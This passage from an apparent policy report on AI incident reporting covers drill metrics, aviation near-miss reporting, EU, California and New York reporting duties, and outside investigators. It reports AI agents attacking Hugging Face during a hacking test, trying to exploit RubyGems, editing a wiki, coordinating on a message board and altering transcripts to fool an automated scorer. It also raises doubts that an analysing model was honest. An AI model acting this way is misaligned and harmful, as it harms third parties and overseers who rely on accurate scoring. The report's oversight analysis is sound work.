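| H | 7 | Never arrived | No |

The median time to acknowledgement is 3.5 minutes, but only four of the eight warnings reached someone with authority within 30 minutes, and only five (63%) have a recorded outcome. The median time to reach a person with authority is 23.5 minutes if the lab leaves out warnings G and H, and 33 minutes if it counts them as slower than all the others. A manager with a 30-minute target could therefore meet it by leaving out the two worst failures.

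Eight warnings are too few to show a trend. The 95% confidence interval for the share that arrived within 30 minutes runs from about 16% to 84%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 80%, the lab would need about 39 planted warnings before the change and 39 after it. Until it has that many, it will learn more by tracing warnings G and H back to the last person who had each one.

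The same measures work for real incidents. For example, going by the dates in OpenAI's timeline, the leaders of the July response still did not know about the late-May sighting of the message board about 40 days after it happened.

### Near-miss reporting in aviation

Drills test only the failures somebody has imagined. Near misses can reveal others, if people report them. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a controller's clearance and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

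The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA staff remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database, and they return a dated slip that proves the person reported.

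FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the agency learns of a violation some other way, it normally waives the penalty if the person reported it within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. Under similar rules for AI incidents, a responder who forgot to tell colleagues about a message board would be protected from punishment, but a manager who knowingly bypassed a required check would not.

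AI has no widely used equivalent of aviation's reporting system, and copying it would be difficult. Aviation has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name usually hides the reporter. Only a few labs run tests like ExploitGym, so a report about such a test could identify the company and perhaps the engineer. The organisation that collects the reports might therefore have to combine several cases or delay publication. It should also avoid treating the number of reports as an accident rate, since reports could increase because there is more danger or because people trust the reporting system more.

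### What the law requires companies to report

The European Union's AI Act contains two relevant duties. One, in Article 73, is to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some uses in areas such as hiring and health care. Sidhu and colleagues list the harms that count: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A company has 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else.

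In the invented hospital case, the heart attack patient's nine-hour wait could require a report under Article 73 if the law classed the sorting model as high-risk. If a nurse had spotted the message in time, the same failed handoffs would have caused no harm and Article 73 would not apply. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the reporting duty is part of monitoring products after they reach the market, so it would seldom cover a test inside a lab either.

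Article 73 may also have little effect for another year. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments delayed the obligations for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the later date applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it will probably cover few stand-alone systems until then, because Section 1 defines which systems are high-risk.

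Article 55 matters more to AI labs because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act never mentions near misses, but the accompanying Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, mentions them three times. For example, under the code a near miss can require a company to reassess its safety framework. The code also states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This removes one reason not to report, though it gives less protection than the FAA's waiver of penalties.

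OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it did not formally report another episode, in which outside researchers said its agents had tried to exploit a flaw in the software registry RubyGems. OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Hennis wrote that OpenAI had reported its agents' edits to a German wiki, but Euractiv wrote ten days later that it had not. Euractiv's version deserves more weight because its reporter dealt directly with the European Commission. Outsiders revealed both the RubyGems and wiki episodes. After the wiki episode, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

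Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October that it is in dispute whether Article 55 covers an incident inside a test. The Act exempts research. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might treat the break-ins as failures to assess risk during internal research. Officially, the Commission has only asked for information and is studying the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

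California's SB 53 requires companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count. A company has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

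Lawyers could argue either way about the Hugging Face attack. It injured nobody, so the deception clause is the most likely to apply. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not cover the attack. But Wijk and colleagues found that when agents wrote about altering their transcripts, they always meant to fool the automated scorer, never a human. It is doubtful whether that counts as subverting OpenAI's monitoring.

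New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adopts California's definition. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Members of the public will also be able to report incidents, and the report must specify whether the incident involved internal use of a model (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), compared with $1 million per violation in California.

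| Duty | Would it capture a failed handoff without harm? | Would it capture an incident inside a test? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No | Rarely, because it covers products on the market |
| EU, Article 55 | No, although the Code of Practice uses near misses | Disputed |
| California, SB 53 | Only if a model's deception also meets the fourth definition | Yes, if it causes the listed harm; deception counts unless the test was designed to elicit it |
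| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California, and the report must mention internal use |

Even a reportable incident may leave no record of the handoff. Sidhu and colleagues describe a European reporting template in which companies at first have to state only what went wrong with the system and the likely cause. New York asks for a "short and plain statement". A company could complete either report accurately without mentioning that one team had warned another. Regulators could easily fix this by also asking who first noticed the problem and when someone with authority to stop it found out.

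### Outside investigators and embedded assessors

Regulators also depend on companies to describe their own failures, which is why outside access matters. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was the first of its kind at OpenAI on this scale, and its terms were narrow. OpenAI first agreed to two days on its premises and later extended this to six. The three investigators had seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it did not examine the training runs in May where the message board began. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the agreement.

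Within those limits, the investigators had considerable access. They read transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment, and they published a statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. But they could not query the model behind most of the attack. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. They write that Sol made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

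Jackson and Ford object that the company that built the model chose the investigators and decided what they could see. The extra days support their concern about access, since Greenblatt said the team's understanding "shifted greatly" once it had a fuller dataset. For tracing handoffs, the investigation's limited scope was a bigger problem than its limited time, because six more days of reading agents' messages would not have revealed who at OpenAI heard about the message board in May.

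METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four break-ins is wider. It includes access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced a continuing arrangement that gives six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

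METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows why it is worth giving reviewers access to unpublished evidence. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk from its models as low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

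| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication | Could it trace a warning between teams? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Six days; selected data and interviews | Could redact non-public information | No, out of scope |
| METR on Anthropic's break-ins | Eight weeks, extendable; transcripts and staff | Not stated | Probably, inside Anthropic |
| METR's review of the risk report | The report, including withheld examples | Could have vetoed it | No |
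| METR staff at Anthropic | Similar to employees | No veto; narrow redactions | Yes, if they choose to look |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Varies with the agreed scope | Redactions and requests for delay | Depends on the scope |

Anthropic compared the METR staff embedded there to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Both have daily access, but Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, while a bank cannot send its examiners away. Embedded assessors may also come to share the company's assumptions, as a lab's own risk staff may. METR appears in every row of the table except possibly the last, where it is one of four, so a mistake in its methods could affect the scrutiny of both labs. Using different assessors for different questions would reduce that risk. A lab could also let its assessors plant the warnings in its drills, since the assessors have no reason to want good results.

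### An investigation board for AI

The independent American agency that Dixon and Frase propose would not need a company's consent to investigate. They model it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can issue subpoenas and chooses its own questions. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign legal blame. American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, and it makes recommendations instead of imposing fines. A similar board could ask both Anthropic and Irregular what "no internet access" meant, and ask OpenAI's May team whom it told.

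Companies would worry that an investigation might expose trade secrets, customers' data or unfixed software flaws, and the board's own files would attract hackers. These are serious risks, but the board would rarely need a copy of a model to find out who had received a warning. It could examine sensitive logs on the company's premises and publish only the relevant parts. Similarly, the NTSB is not allowed to release cockpit recordings but can publish relevant parts of the transcript.

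Expertise is harder to find, because few people can analyse the transcripts of thousands of agents, and labs can pay them more than a government can. The NTSB deals with this by borrowing technical staff from manufacturers and airlines for its investigations, while excluding their lawyers and insurers. The borrowed staff know the equipment, but their employers have an interest in the result, so an AI board would need enough experts of its own to recognise a self-serving explanation.

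The cost would also be considerable. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues free computing credits, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days. At that rate, 40 working days would cost about $2.7 million before salaries. A board that accepted free computing from the company under investigation would lose some of its independence, so its budget would have to cover the computing. It could limit the total by taking only a few cases a year, such as those that harm outsiders or involve several companies, along with an occasional near miss.

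Investigations can also be too slow. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the death in Tempe, and a lab may replace a model several times in that period. An AI board could publish the basic facts within a month and issue urgent recommendations as soon as the evidence supported them, without waiting for its final judgement on causes.
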